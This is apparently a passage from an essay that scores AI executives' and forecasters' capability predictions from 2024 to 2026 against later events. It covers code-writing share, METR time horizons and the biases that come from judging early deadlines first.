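jessicata called Musk's 2024 claim "mostly false", because AI was already superhuman at some things and poor at others. Marcus's criticism in September 2026 was harsher. Nothing in METR's tests suggests that Musk's next deadline will go better, since models still lose to people at judging arguments. Suleyman's claim was about what AI can keep doing on its own, and 27 hours is impressive but not infinite.

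Altman's claim is harder to score because he said "may". Companies began using agents in 2025, mainly to write software, but by December few could show that agents had changed how much the company produced.

Whether Amodei was wrong depends on what he meant by "the code". If AI writes 900 routine lines in a minute and an engineer spends all day on the 100 difficult ones, AI has written 90% of the code but done very little of the work. jessicata didn't think the number of lines was a relevant measure and scored the forecast as false. A commenter replied that counting lines was the natural reading, while another reader linked to an analysis that found the claim false by that measure even at Anthropic.

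Executives at other companies made similar forecasts that spring, which makes code the best available comparison between market positions:

| Speaker | Company | Forecast in spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | AI writes most of the code for Meta's work on coding agents in 12 to 18 months |
| Kevin Scott, chief technology officer | Microsoft | AI writes 95% of code within five years |
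| Arvind Krishna, chief executive | IBM | AI could write 20–30% of code, not 90% |

The order of the forecasts matches the incentive explanation. Anthropic sold coding tools and needed capital, while Microsoft and IBM had large existing businesses. At the South by Southwest festival, Krishna was responding directly to Amodei's forecast, so the two were at least discussing the same thing.

By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. Amodei's forecast was too early, but Krishna's range was far too low for those companies. AI may reach Scott's 95% well before 2030. Ordinary companies have moved more slowly, so Krishna may have been more accurate about his own customers.

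### Cautious claims that events overtook

People rarely check cautious forecasts, partly because few of them have deadlines. In December 2024, Sundar Pichai told the *New York Times* DealBook Summit that progress would continue but get harder in 2025 because "the low-hanging fruit is gone". But the 2025 models improved quickly, and by November 2026 AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Pichai may have been right that the work got harder for researchers, but AI's abilities didn't stall.

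The Riemann proof also shows that a forecast can miss its deadline and still be close. According to jessicata's review, Aidan McLau had given a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven problems. Someone who had called the idea absurd would have seemed right in December 2025, but the proof came 11 months later.

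Outside forecasters with no AI company to protect have also been too cautious. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The median expert also expected AI to reach eight hours around 2030. If METR's 3.6-month doubling time also applies at the 80% success rate, getting from 3.1 hours to eight would take about five months.

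Early in the year, one forecaster published a correction titled *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The forecaster had expected a time horizon of 24 hours, at a 50% success rate, by the end of 2026, but Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. METR's figure of 27 hours in November suggests that the original forecast was quite good, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

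### Which way the errors lean

Musk's and Amodei's forecasts were too early, and Krishna's and Pichai's were too cautious. Market position predicts all four errors but doesn't fit other cases. Suleyman, who works for a hyperscaler, was much too bold, and Schrittwieser, who works for a challenger, was about right. People with no laboratory to finance were also far too early. The pseudonymous commentator @kimmonismus, for example, predicted that the AI agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within another six months.

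Choosing examples after the fact makes any such tally unreliable. As jessicata points out, people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI soon.

Early forecasts are also tested first. Suppose ten executives each name a different year from 2025 to 2034, and AGI arrives in 2030. Five are too early, four are too late and one is right, so as a group they are almost unbiased. But anyone who scored them at the end of 2026 would find two misses, both too early, and conclude that AI executives always exaggerate. The executives who named 2031 or later can't be proved wrong until AGI arrives.

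A forecast that something will happen "within" some number of years is still technically correct if it happens much sooner. Scott, for example, said AI would write 95% of code within five years, so his forecast would hold even if it happened in 2026. Forecasts could be scored more fairly if executives gave a probability for each of several years, as Hassabis did for one.

Anthropic's forecast of AI at the level of a Nobel laureate by late 2026 or early 2027 is the next important test of a challenger's date. A commenter on jessicata's review noted that the forecast doesn't require AI to make Nobel-level discoveries, which usually take years. By November 2026, models could often complete checkable tasks that would take a person more than a day, but they failed to design a single useful evaluation for METR, which is hard to reconcile with having a Nobel laureate's judgment.
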